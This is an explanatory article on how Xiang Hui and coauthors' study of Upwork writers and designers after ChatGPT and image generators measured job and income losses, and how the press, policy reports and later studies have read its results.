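# How Xiang Hui's Study of Freelancers and Generative AI Has Been Read in the Debate over AI and Jobs

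## What the freelancer study measured and found

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content from a person's description of what they want. It reached the general public in 2022, when the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in April and July and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30. Economists could not tell from theory alone whether these tools would make people who write or draw for a living more productive or lead clients to stop hiring them. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) were among the first to study the question with employment records. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, they found that freelancers in writing and design on the website Upwork lost jobs and income after the releases, relative to freelancers in other fields. People have since cited the result as evidence that AI is taking jobs,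 that it replaces workers more than it helps them, and that freelancers show what will happen to everyone else. How well the result supports these claims depends on what the study measured.

Xiang Hui studies digital platforms and the economics of technology at the Olin Business School of Washington University in St. Louis. He wrote the paper with Oren Reshef, who works at the same university, and Luofeng Zhou, who was then at New York University.

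Hui and colleagues posted the first version of their study on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on July 31, 2023. CESifo, a research network based in Munich, released a version in August 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in November 2024. The estimates for writers are the same in the August 2023 and November 2024 versions, while the analysis of designers moved from a check in the appendix to a main result.

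### Upwork and its records

Upwork is an online labor market where clients hire freelancers for short, usually remote projects. A client posts a job describing the work, required skills and timeline, and offers either hourly pay or a fixed price. Freelancers send proposals, or the client invites particular people to apply, and after some negotiation the client hires one or more of them.

The authors chose Upwork because an effect might show up there long before it appeared in ordinary employment statistics. A salaried copywriter also answers email and goes to meetings, so an employer cannot easily replace the whole job with a chatbot, but a client who buys one proofreading job at a time can try a chatbot next week. The authors warn that the size of any effect on Upwork may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Upwork also publishes the data researchers need, because each freelancer's profile lists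 past jobs and what they paid.

In April 2023, Hui and colleagues collected the profiles of 568,647 freelancers in 215 occupations. They kept people who worked in a single field and had completed at least one job. Because some freelancers stage fake jobs to build up a record, they dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of the average of their first five. That left about 80,000 people, 79,322 of them in the ChatGPT analysis. For each person, the researchers counted the jobs started each month from January 2022 to April 2023 and added up the income from those jobs.

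Most of these freelancers use Upwork only occasionally. The average freelancer in the ChatGPT sample started a job in 18% of months and earned about $181 a month, including many months with no earnings.

### Writers against everyone else

The study used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change over time in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a less affected one. The affected group was freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting. Earlier research had ranked writing among the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, and the authors found that when people searched Google for "GPT" together with a type of work, the type was most often "writing". The comparison group was freelancers in the other occupations, except designers. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article the authors later wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists administrative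 services, video editing and data entry as examples of work they expected the early tools to affect little or not at all.

Hui and his coauthors then ran the same test on freelancers in design, image editing and art, using April 2022 as the cutoff. Because the tool, date and workers were all different, an unrelated event in late 2022 is less likely to explain both results.

The regression behind both tests is:

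Yᵢₜ = β (Postₜ × Tᵢ) + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for freelancer i in month t, such as the number of jobs started. Postₜ equals 1 in months after the release and 0 before it, and Tᵢ equals 1 for freelancers in the affected occupations and 0 for the rest. Their product is therefore 1 only for affected freelancers after the release, and the coefficient of interest, β, is the extra change in their outcome. Xᵢₜ covers characteristics that vary over time, namely the freelancer's feedback score, past income and number of previous jobs. αᵢ is a constant for each person that removes lasting differences such as talent or country. δₜ is a constant for each month that removes effects common to all freelancers, such as a slow December. εᵢₜ is the remaining unexplained variation.

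Because δₜ removes the common trend, β measures a relative decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers on a platform go from 1,000 jobs a month before a new tool comes out to 1,050 afterwards, a gain of 5%, while freelancers in other fields go from 10,000 to 10,800, a gain of 8%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of minus 3 percentage points, even though writers got more jobs than before. The 30 "lost" jobs are the gap between the 1,050 that writers got and the 1,080 they would have had with 8% growth. A negative β could also reflect an outright fall, and the paper's tables do not give writers' totals before and after, so a reader cannot tell which happened on Upwork.

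The estimate therefore depends on the comparison group. The authors must assume that without ChatGPT, writers would have followed the same trend as the other freelancers, and that ChatGPT didn't affect those others. They concede that the second assumption is shaky because ChatGPT can help with many kinds of work, and for that reason they call their estimate a lower bound on the true effect. That is correct if ChatGPT also took work away from the comparison group, but if it brought that group extra work, the estimate would overstate the harm to writers. This is less of a problem for the designer test, because image generators are of little use in work such as accounting.

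### The estimates

Each figure below is an estimate of β, with its standard error in brackets. The standard error measures statistical uncertainty. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error.

| Outcome | Writers, after ChatGPT | Designers, after image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.021 (0.005) |
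| Income per month | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.052 (0.019) |
| Any new job in the month | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.014 (0.003) |
| Jobs, in months with work | −0.047 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Income, in months with work | −0.051 (0.033) | −0.028 (0.019) |

Hui and colleagues interpret the first two rows as declines of 2.0% in jobs and 5.2% in income for writers, and of 2.1% and 5.2% for designers. They also found no sign that a strong track record protected freelancers.

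The third row is in percentage points. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 points. If the base is the 18% in the paper's descriptive statistics, the chance dropped to 16.8%, a loss of about 7%. The observation counts in the regressions imply a lower base of 14% (171,541 of 1,236,052 freelancer-months had a new job), which makes the loss about 9%. Both bases cover the whole sample, so the figure for writers alone may differ somewhat. The authors put the loss at about 10%, but elsewhere in the paper, and in their column for the economics site VoxEU, they write that freelancers became "1.2% less likely" to get work, which makes the drop sound several times smaller than it was.

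### Why 2% and 5% are not quite percentages

The percentages in the first two rows have a subtler problem. Economists often study the logarithm of income because a small change in it is close to a percentage change. But zero has no logarithm, and most freelancer-months are zeros. The authors therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh(y) = log(y + √(1 + y²)), which equals 0 at 0 and is close to the logarithm plus a constant for large values.

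This does little harm for people who keep working. A freelancer whose monthly income falls from $600 to $300 moves by 0.69 on the new scale, whether the researcher records income in dollars or cents. But one whose income falls from $300 to nothing moves by 6.4 if it is recorded in dollars and 11.0 if it is recorded in cents, so the change can't be read as a percentage, which would be the same in either unit.

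Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that whenever a treatment changes the share of people at zero, a researcher can make the average effect on this scale as large or as small as desired by changing the units. They re-ran ten papers from the *American Economic Review* with the outcome multiplied by 100, and in five of them the estimate changed by more than 100%. Of the 11 papers in that journal since 2018 that interpreted the size of an arcsinh effect, ten read it as a percentage.

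Chen and Roth do not discuss the freelancer study, but their rule of thumb can be applied to it. Multiplying the outcome by a factor a shifts the estimate by roughly log(a) times the change in the share of nonzero outcomes. Measuring writers' income in cents instead of dollars would add about 4.6 × (−0.012), or −0.055, to the estimate and turn the reported 5.2% decline into one near 11%. The direction would stay the same, but the size depends on an arbitrary choice of currency unit.

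One alternative they recommend is Poisson regression, which models the average outcome directly and can handle zeros. Calculating exp(β) − 1 from its coefficient gives a true percentage change in that average. The freelancer study's appendix includes Poisson estimates for the number of jobs, but not for income. The coefficient for writers is −0.154 (standard error 0.060), which means about 14% fewer jobs, with a plausible range from 4% to 24%. For designers it is −0.053, with a standard error of 0.314, which is so large that the data are consistent with anything from half as many jobs to a large increase.

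The 14% cannot simply replace the 2%, because Poisson rests on its own assumption in a difference-in-differences setting, that without AI the average number of jobs would have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Still, the other results in the table also suggest a drop larger than 2%. If 7% to 9% fewer writers found work in a given month, and those who did took about 5% fewer jobs, the total should be down by roughly 11% to 13%. The familiar 2% probably understates how much work writers lost relative to other freelancers.

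### How well the results hold up

As a first check, Hui and colleagues estimated the gap between the groups month by month, since ChatGPT could hardly be the cause if writers had already been falling behind in the summer of 2022. They found similar trends before the releases, then a decline that kept growing until the data ended. For writers, the data ended only five months after ChatGPT came out.

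Next they matched affected freelancers with others who had similar past work, income, education, ratings and hourly rates. The income effect grew to 7.4% for writers and slipped to 4.8% for designers, both significant. (Oddly, the matched sample for writers has more freelancer-months than the unmatched one, although matching normally throws people out.)

To rule out seasonal swings, the researchers also compared affected freelancers with themselves in the same calendar months a year earlier. On this measure, income fell by 9.5% for writers and 17.0% for designers. But this comparison leaves out the other occupations, so a general slump on Upwork would look like an effect of AI. The drop in writers' chance of getting any job, which was clear in the main results, is only 0.3 percentage points here and is not statistically significant.

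The income result is weakest in the version without the control variables. Writers' jobs still fall by 1.5%, but the estimated fall in their income is 3.5% with a standard error of 2.3, which is not statistically significant. For designers, the estimated fall in income shrinks from 5.2% to 2.2%, which is also not significant. The authors describe these estimates as largely the same size and somewhat noisier, which seems generous for the designers' income. There is some reason to take this version seriously, because two of the controls are past income and previous jobs, and ChatGPT may itself have lowered both after November 2022. The fall in income depends more on how the authors set up the regression than the fall in the number of jobs does.

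### What the data leave out

The authors collected their Upwork data once, in April 2023, and reconstructed the earlier months from the profiles they found. The sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then or had a private profile. If ChatGPT drove some writers off the site, the people it hurt most are not in the sample. The data also leave out work outside Upwork, so a writer who lost a client there and found one elsewhere is counted only as having lost work. The authors cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers move between platforms.

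The researchers also could not observe demand directly. They collected some job postings, but only for jobs that someone in their data had already won, and about half of those were private. They could not tell how many writing jobs clients posted each month, including those nobody filled. They also did not know who used AI, so some freelancers counted as harmed by ChatGPT may have used it every day, and some clients may have stopped hiring without ever having used it.

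The authors say they cannot separate demand from supply, because three different changes would produce the same negative β. Jobs per writer would fall if clients wrote their own copy with ChatGPT. They would also fall if clients hired as much as ever but newcomers used ChatGPT to produce passable text and took a share of the work, or if experienced writers lost interest and bid less often.

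## How the press and official reports used it as evidence of job loss

Journalists and officials have cited the freelancer study as evidence that AI is taking jobs. That claim can mean at least four things: that freelancers in exposed occupations get fewer contracts relative to other freelancers, that there are fewer contracts in total, that people are leaving the occupation, or that unemployment is rising. The data Hui and colleagues collected can support only the first, a relative decline in contracts per freelancer.

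### What each kind of job loss would look like in the data

The total number of contracts depends on how many freelancers there are and how much work each one gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 writers get three jobs a month each, for a total of 300. ChatGPT then helps another 30 people set up as writers, and each writer now gets 2.5 jobs a month. The average writer has lost 17% of their work, but the total has risen to 325. The study doesn't establish an outright fall in jobs per writer either, and even that would not prove that clients were buying less writing.

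Other researchers have looked at totals more directly. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst, Merola and colleagues (2025), describes work from 2023 which found that writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both fell in number after ChatGPT came out, with demand falling faster than supply. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that freelance postings for content writing "declined sharply", though much of that paper concerns each activity's share of the marketplace, which can shrink while the activity itself grows. Total demand for freelance writing may well have fallen, but the evidence for it comes from outside the freelancer study.

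People who leave the occupation are nearly impossible to detect in the Upwork data, which omit closed accounts. A writer who gave up but left their profile online looks the same as one who is still searching for work. Hui and colleagues also could not observe earlier versions of a profile, so a copywriter who had relabeled themselves a marketing consultant in February 2023 would probably count as part of the comparison group for the whole period.

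The study is even weaker evidence of unemployment. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no work and are looking for some. An Upwork profile doesn't show whether its owner also has a salaried job, and average earnings of about $181 a month suggest that many freelancers have another source of income. Only 16% of the freelancers in the ChatGPT sample lived in the United States, so most of the losses would not appear in American unemployment figures. Hui and his coauthors write that extrapolating to the whole labor market is beyond the scope of their paper, although they add that even a much smaller effect there would matter.

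### The authors' own wording

The paper's wording made it easy for reporters to confuse these meanings. In the introduction, Hui and colleagues report the 2% and 5.2% declines "compared with freelancers in less-affected occupations". In the conclusion, they omit the comparison and write that ChatGPT "led to a 2% drop in the number of jobs on the platform", which, read literally, is a claim about all the work on Upwork. Their columns for VoxEU and Brookings also give the percentages without making clear that they are relative.

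The paper's calculation of Upwork's possible losses also depends on this confusion. Hui and colleagues take Upwork's 2023 revenue of about $689 million, treat their income estimate as a 5.2% drop in transactions, and conclude that the company could lose about $34 million a year if AI became able to do every kind of job on the site. (5.2% of $689 million is nearer $36 million.) But the 5.2% measures how far writers' income fell relative to that of other freelancers. If AI affected every occupation, there would be no unaffected group to compare with, and the estimate could not show how Upwork's total revenue had changed.

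The Brookings article describes the declines as comparable in size to the effects of industrial robots. The robot research cited in the paper measured employment across whole local labor markets in the United States. A relative decline among writers on one website might be a similar percentage, but it affects far fewer workers.

### Press coverage in 2023

The business school where Hui and Reshef work announced the findings on August 24, 2023, while the paper was still under review. Koziatek (2023), in *Study: AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income*, quoted Hui describing ChatGPT as "like a bomb going off, making everybody aware of it". He was talking about publicity, although the bomb comparison alone could be mistaken for a description of what happened to writers' jobs. The publicity matters for the method, since the study treats the release as a sudden shock partly because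 so many people heard of the technology at once.

The announcement also reported larger losses for designers than the published 2024 version does, at 3.7% of jobs and 9.4% of income rather than 2.1% and 5.2%. Koziatek described designers' losses as "even steeper" than writers', but that difference disappeared in the revised estimates. Reshef did stress in the announcement that the team had looked only at the short run, and said that people might find new jobs working with AI that nobody had thought of yet.

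Later that year, just after the Hollywood strikes, the entertainment news site TheWrap covered the paper. *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* begins with a 2% drop in the number of writing jobs on a major platform, which is a claim about total contracts. It then describes the sample as 92,547 freelance writers, but that number is the whole sample in the August 2023 version of the paper, including the freelancers in other fields who were used for comparison.

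TheWrap also repeated that freelancers were "1.2% less likely" to get any work in a given month. The reporter copied this error from Hui and colleagues, who meant 1.2 percentage points. The reporting therefore erred in both directions, turning a relative decline into an absolute one and making the fall in the chance of finding work look about eight times smaller than the study had estimated.

The most prominent reading came from John Burn-Murdoch, the chief data reporter of the *Financial Times*. In a column and a social media thread on November 10, 2023, he announced that generative AI was already taking white-collar jobs, but warned that gig work is not representative of white-collar work. The technology forum Slashdot reposted part of the column the same day under the headline *Generative AI Already Taking White Collar Jobs and Wages in Online Freelancing World* (2023). The excerpt included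 only one sentence of the warning, that online freelancing "covers a very particular form of white-collar work and of labour market". However, Slashdot's editors limited the headline's claim to online freelancing, which Burn-Murdoch had not done in his announcement.

The excerpt on Slashdot describes a significant drop in jobs for copywriters and graphic designers after ChatGPT but leaves out the comparison group of other freelancers. Several readers then objected that the technology industry was in a slump, and one pointed out that companies cut contractors first in any downturn. The objection was reasonable given what they had read, but the study largely answers it, because the freelancers in the comparison group were contractors too and went through the same slump. A downturn could explain the result only if it hit writing harder than other freelance work, for example because companies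 cut their marketing budgets first.

Burn-Murdoch also concluded, in the passage on Slashdot, that AI seemed to devalue the work freelancers still had, since their earnings fell more steeply than their number of jobs. The 2% fall in jobs and 5.2% fall in earnings do not establish this, because both are on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, where the two outcomes are not comparable. Going from one job to none is a drop of 0.88 on that scale, while going from $300 to nothing is a drop of 6.4. If more writers had months with no work, income would appear to fall further than jobs even if the pay for each job stayed the same.

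A better check uses only the months in which people worked. In those months, writers' jobs fell by 4.7% and their income by 5.1%, so pay per job hardly changed. Hui and colleagues also divided income by jobs to get a rough average price, and found that high-quality freelancers had not lowered their prices significantly. They could not see what clients offered, which also weakens TheWrap's statement that freelancers faced "lower pay offered".

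His broadest inference was that regulation will decide how AI affects jobs. That may turn out to be right, but the study doesn't compare regulatory regimes. Writers and the comparison group worked on the same site, with equally little protection against losing a client. The freelancers lived in many countries with different labor laws, but to test who lost most, the researchers compared them by track record, skill level and price, not by country.

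If regulation slows the replacement of workers, one would expect unprotected freelancers to lose work early. But one would expect the same if single projects are simply easier to hand to a chatbot than salaried jobs. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need people who do similar work under different rules. Hollywood may offer such a case, since according to TheWrap the writers' 2023 contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI. (That rule came from a union negotiation, so it would be evidence about bargaining as much as about regulation.)

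INFORMS, the journal's publisher, publicized the study again in March 2025 with a press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, which was mainly about losses among top performers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments by an international group of experts, also cites the study as one example of AI's effect on particular jobs. According to the report, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had "declined by 2%" and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. The citation (reference 767) is to the August 2023 working paper, whose estimates for writers match the published ones.

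The wording is less accurate because it turns a relative change in jobs per freelancer into a fall in the number of writing jobs on the platform. The estimate is also an average over the five months from December 2022 to April 2023, not the level reached after four months. It would be more accurate to say that freelance writers on one platform got about 2% fewer jobs than they would have if their work had followed the trend in other fields, though 2% probably understates the relative loss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues come closer in their review, where they describe the 2% as a decrease in the jobs that freelancers in exposed occupations get each month, but they also omit the comparison group.

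The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes the study among seven citations for the idea that firms may cut employment or wages when AI lets them produce the same output with fewer workers. The study supports this idea less well, because Hui and colleagues did not measure anyone's productivity or the output of the firms that hired freelancers.

The report's summary for policymakers goes further, describing freelance markets as early evidence that AI has reduced demand for writing and translation. The freelancer study can't establish this on its own, because it doesn't separate demand from supply. But the summary also draws on research by Teutloff and colleagues, who sorted job posts by skill and found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Job posts reflect demand much more directly than freelancers' work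 histories do.

The report puts the Upwork result in good context. It first describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment, then presents the Upwork result as an example of concentrated effects on specific jobs. A reader of all three is unlikely to conclude that freelancers' losses have raised unemployment. The findings are compatible because a group as small as freelance writers could lose a good deal of work without noticeably changing total national employment.

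The 2024 *Economic Report of the President*, which the US Council of Economic Advisers prepares, cites an earlier paper by Hui, not his study of freelancers. In that paper, Hui, Erik Brynjolfsson and Meng Liu found that machine translation on eBay increased international trade.

### From the findings to policy

The Brookings article recommends that governments retrain workers, update labor protections, and support complementarity, which means arranging work so that AI makes people more productive instead of replacing them. It also calls for closer tracking of AI's effects through federal labor data programs.

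The case for tracking requires the fewest extra assumptions. The decline on Upwork appeared within months, probably too early for conventional employment statistics to show it. A government that wants early warning would benefit from watching markets where clients can quickly change their hiring.

The authors point out that freelancers often have no unemployment insurance or employer-sponsored retirement savings, and that they have faced legal obstacles to forming unions. All of this was true before ChatGPT. The study adds a recent example of the kind of loss that insurance might cover, but it didn't include salaried employees, so it can't show that freelancers suffered more than people with better protection.

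The study also doesn't show how badly anyone needed the money. A 5.2% loss on the sample's average monthly earnings is about $9. Insurance would do little if everyone lost $9 but would help a lot if a few people lost most of their income, and the average loss could be the same either way. Anyone who favors new protections must also assume that they would not make clients even more eager to use AI. American unemployment insurance and federal training programs would probably do nothing for the roughly five in six freelancers who lived outside the United States.

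Retraining can help only if there is other work to move into, affected freelancers can learn to do it, and public programs can teach them. Hui and colleagues suggest courses in using generative AI, but they couldn't see which freelancers used AI, so they have no evidence that those who learned to use it kept more of their work. Studies of whether retraining works have had mixed results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

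Hui and his coauthors base their argument for complementarity mostly on other research. Their own study found that AI reduced freelancers' work on balance, which is a reason to want a better outcome but doesn't show how to achieve one. For that they draw on economic history, in which new technologies eventually created new kinds of jobs, and on the eBay study, in which cheaper translation led to more trade. The freelancer study has no data on whether a government can steer companies toward uses of AI that help workers.

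In their VoxEU column, Hui and his co-authors also claim that employers are better placed than workers to capture the value AI creates. That claim could support taxing or redistributing some of the gains, though they don't propose doing so. But the study has no data on what clients saved, how good the AI's work was, or whether clients passed any savings on to their own customers. If inexperienced freelancers used ChatGPT to win jobs from established ones, some of the gains went to workers.

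## Whether the study shows AI replacing workers or helping them

If newcomers used ChatGPT to win jobs from established writers, it helped some workers and hurt others. Economists call AI a substitute for workers when it does their work and so reduces demand for their labor. They say it augments, or complements, workers when it makes them more productive at work they still do. Hui and colleagues conclude that generative AI was "a net substitute for workers in the short run". Because this is a net effect, ChatGPT may still have made some freelancers faster, but the researchers infer from the fall in jobs and income that any such help was smaller than the harm.

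### How AI can raise productivity and reduce hiring

The best-known evidence that AI helps workers comes from studies that gave workers AI and measured their output. The Brookings article Hui co-wrote cites two of them. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that AI raised productivity in writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found the same in customer support. The people in these studies already had work to do, so the results don't show how AI affects the number of people clients hire.

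Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer produces 10 product descriptions a day and clients want 1,000 a day, enough work for 100 writers. ChatGPT doubles each writer's output to 20. If clients still want 1,000 descriptions, they need only 50 writers. If lower prices lead them to order 1,500, they need 75, and if they order 3,000, they need 150. Output per writer doubles in every case, but employment grows only if orders more than double. Clients can also use ChatGPT themselves. If they want 3,000 descriptions but produce 2,000 of them in-house, they need only 50 freelancers.

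The productivity experiments and the losses on Upwork are therefore compatible. But a fall in jobs per freelancer isn't enough evidence to call AI a "substitute", because newcomers might be taking a share of the work.

### Whether the best freelancers lost the most

Hui and his coauthors also tested whether a good track record protected freelancers. They used six measures of quality and estimated how much the effect of AI changed as each measure rose. A negative number in the table below means better freelancers lost more. Bold marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

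| Measure of quality | Writers' jobs | Writers' income | Designers' jobs | Designers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | −0.002 | −0.015 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Past income | **−0.005** | −0.017 | **−0.011** | **−0.033** |
| Skill level of past jobs | **−0.012** | −0.027 | **−0.031** | **−0.088** |
| "Top Rated" badge (seen April 2023) | **−0.024** | **−0.087** | −0.005 | −0.039 |
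| Hourly rate (seen April 2023) | **−0.010** | **−0.043** | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Success rate (seen April 2023) | **−0.028** | **−0.107** | **−0.025** | **−0.097** |

In the paper, Hui and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" that AI hurt top freelancers disproportionately. By March 2025, the result was being stated without that caution. The INFORMS press release lists "Top Performers are Hit Hardest" as a key takeaway and quotes Hui as saying that high-quality freelancers "are losing out more than anyone else". The Brookings article also presents the result as a finding.

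The paper's wording is closer to what the table supports. For writers' income, only three measures are significant, and the researchers observed them only in April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. A writer who had lost clients by then might have cut their rate or lost their badge, so these measures may partly reflect ChatGPT's effects. The evidence for designers is better because past income and skill level both date from before the image generators came out.

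Comparing established freelancers with occasional ones raises a further problem. Suppose one writer finds work in 40% of months and another in 5%, and AI reduces both chances by a tenth. The first writer's chance falls by 4 percentage points and the second's by half a point. The study's main outcomes depend heavily on whether someone worked at all in a month, so the busier writer would appear much harder hit, although both lost the same proportion of their work. This alone could account for some of the pattern in the table.

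One figure in the press release is also about 100 times too large. In the release, Hui says that for every 1% increase in past earnings, freelancers lost an additional 0.5% of job opportunities and 1.7% of monthly income. The October 2024 manuscript gives the same figures for writers. At that rate, a writer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would have lost an additional 102% of their income.

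The mistake comes from the units. Past and current income are both measured on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which behaves roughly like a logarithm, so a coefficient of −0.017 means that 1% more past income goes with a further loss of about 0.017%. A writer with ten times the past income would lose about 4% more (0.017 × ln 10 ≈ 0.039), and this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The corresponding figure for jobs is about 1.2%.

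In the August 2023 version, Hui and colleagues compared freelancers above and below the median past income. Writers above the median lost an additional 2.9% of income, which was not significant. The two groups' past incomes surely differed by far more than 1%. Hui was still using the uncorrected figures four months after the journal published the paper.

Even if top freelancers did lose more, AI need not have replaced them directly. The authors offer three explanations. Top freelancers may do kinds of work that AI can take over more easily. Weaker freelancers may have adopted AI more readily and gained more from it. Or top freelancers may have lost clients because they kept charging high prices when a cheap alternative appeared. The second explanation is a case of augmentation, in which AI helps weaker freelancers compete and stronger ones lose work as a result.

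Hui and his co-authors have shifted their emphasis between these readings. In the 2023 abstract, they suggested that generative AI might "narrow gaps among workers". In the 2024 abstract, they dropped this and wrote that AI may transform the role of human capital (workers' skills and experience). The later Brookings article returns to the first idea and describes AI as "leveling the playing field".

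### What other freelance studies found

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, analyzed posts, bids and payments on a leading freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted jobs by required skills into 1,082 small markets and compared the markets closest to ChatGPT's abilities with the rest. After the release, posts in the exposed markets fell by 22.1% relative to the others, bids by 16.8% and the value of completed work by 31.5%. (These are changes in logarithms, and the exact percentages are nearer 20%, 15% and 27%.)

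This is stronger evidence of substitution than the freelancer study provides, because clients were asking for less work. Individual freelancers felt the change because job posts fell further than bids, so the average job attracted about 15% more bids. But Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image generators, which is evidence against the losses that Hui and his coauthors found among designers.

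Their results for skilled freelancers are more hopeful. Freelancers with perfect ratings increased the programming content of the jobs they bid on by about 19%, compared with 5% for everyone else. People who kept relying on exposed markets lost 20.8% of their monthly income, while those who moved toward programming had no significant loss. But those who moved chose to do so and may have been more capable to begin with, so the gap doesn't prove that moving protected them. Still, Hui and colleagues studied only freelancers who offered services in a single field, so they probably missed many who adapted by adding a second.

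Two other studies of job posts also found falling demand for writing. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for automation-prone work fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The review *AI and jobs* breaks this down into falls of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand fell 20% to 50% for skills AI could replace, but grew for machine learning programming.

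The clearest claim that ChatGPT helped some freelancers comes from Qiao, Rui and Xiong, in *AI and Freelancers*. They followed individual freelancers from May 2022 to October 2023 and used construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could barely do, as the comparison group. Translators' jobs fell by 9.0% and their earnings by 29.7%, but web developers' jobs rose by 6.4% and their earnings by 66.5%. (Most freelancers in the data earned nothing in a typical month, so the earnings percentages depend on arbitrary units, as they do in the freelancer study.)

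Qiao and his coauthors explain the contrast with a model in which n identical workers compete to sell the same service. Each worker's number of jobs is:

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / ((n + 1)b)

Here a is the share of tasks AI can complete, c is the worker's cost per job without AI, S(a) is the size of the market, and b is how quickly the price drops as workers supply more. Better AI lowers the worker's cost, which raises q, but it also leads some clients to stop hiring, which lowers S(a) and therefore q. At first the cost savings have the larger effect. Past an "inflection point", where S′(a) + c = 0, the loss of clients outweighs the savings, and every improvement in AI hurts workers. By this account, translation had passed the inflection point by 2023 and web development had not. The model holds n fixed, though. If AI also brings in new workers, each worker can lose jobs well before the inflection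 point.

The evidence for gains is weaker than the evidence for losses. When Qiao and colleagues applied their test to eleven occupations, only translators and writers lost work. The other nine gained, and photographers gained most, with about 36% more jobs. It is hard to see how a text chatbot could have caused that increase. A more likely explanation is that construction designers, the comparison group, had a bad year for unrelated reasons, which would make every other occupation look better, including web development. This would not change the order of the occupations, so translators and writers would still be at the bottom.

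Experienced translators also lost about 10% more jobs than less experienced ones, with experience measured before ChatGPT came out. That supports the claim about top freelancers, though the authors note that experienced translators may have chosen to leave. Among web developers, experience made no significant difference.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business publication of the University of Pennsylvania, Yiu, Seamans and Raj studied monthly job applications from 312,143 freelancers to see how they responded to ChatGPT. They found that total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. Freelancers who had been active before ChatGPT submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids afterwards, though some of that drop may be ordinary turnover, since some freelancers active at any given date will later leave. Those in shrinking fields such as copywriting and translation often moved to new kinds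 of work, while more people began bidding in software and data analysis. Writers could still have lost heavily if growth in other fields kept the totals steady.

### Why the results differ

Hui and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues measured work per freelancer, which depends on how many people are competing. Liu and colleagues counted job posts, which don't depend directly on how many freelancers want the work but may include jobs that nobody filled. Hui and colleagues' 2% estimate is small compared with the falls in job posts, but their Poisson estimate of 14% is much closer.

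The freelancer study's comparison group includes programmers, so whether its estimate is a lower bound depends partly on what happened to them. Demirci and colleagues found that programmers lost work, while Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained work. The freelancer study also ended too soon after ChatGPT's release for many freelancers to have changed fields.

### Evidence from 2026

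Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6% in the final year, so the losses that Hui and colleagues observed over a few months had persisted.

The paper's main claim is that AI is turning freelance work into a commodity, so that clients see workers as interchangeable and choose more by price. To test this, the authors trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from their self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate, and calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed occupations, the contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed occupations, while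 that of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because a profile also reveals what job someone does. If clients bought less translation, words typical of translators would predict fewer contracts in the model, and the measured contribution of translators' profiles would fall even if clients valued good translators as much as ever.

In a second, more direct test, Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers whose profiles had predicted strong demand before ChatGPT with those whose profiles had not. The gap in contracts between the two groups narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final year. This supports the idea that stronger freelancers lost some of their advantage, although, again, busy freelancers had more contracts to lose.

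The gap between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant, but the 7.9% narrowing in the final year was. UCLA Anderson Review, the magazine of the authors' business school, described this as a 7.9% increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers. But the gap would also narrow if expensive freelancers lost work and cheap ones gained none.

Economists at OpenAI and Upwork give a more optimistic account in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. Both companies have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. The economists compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork and concluded that there is no "simple substitution pattern".

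Their numbers show more sign of replacement than that phrase suggests. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 followed the pattern expected if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers. Either people did the work relatively often with ChatGPT and its share on Upwork fell, or they did it less often with ChatGPT and its share rose. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The comparison also starts after ChatGPT came out, so it misses the first losses.

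The economists also found evidence of new work. Posts that involved AI had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. This suggests that clients will pay for larger projects involving AI, although the figure measures budgets rather than actual payments, and writers who lost proofreading jobs may not be the ones who get the new work.

### How other researchers use the study

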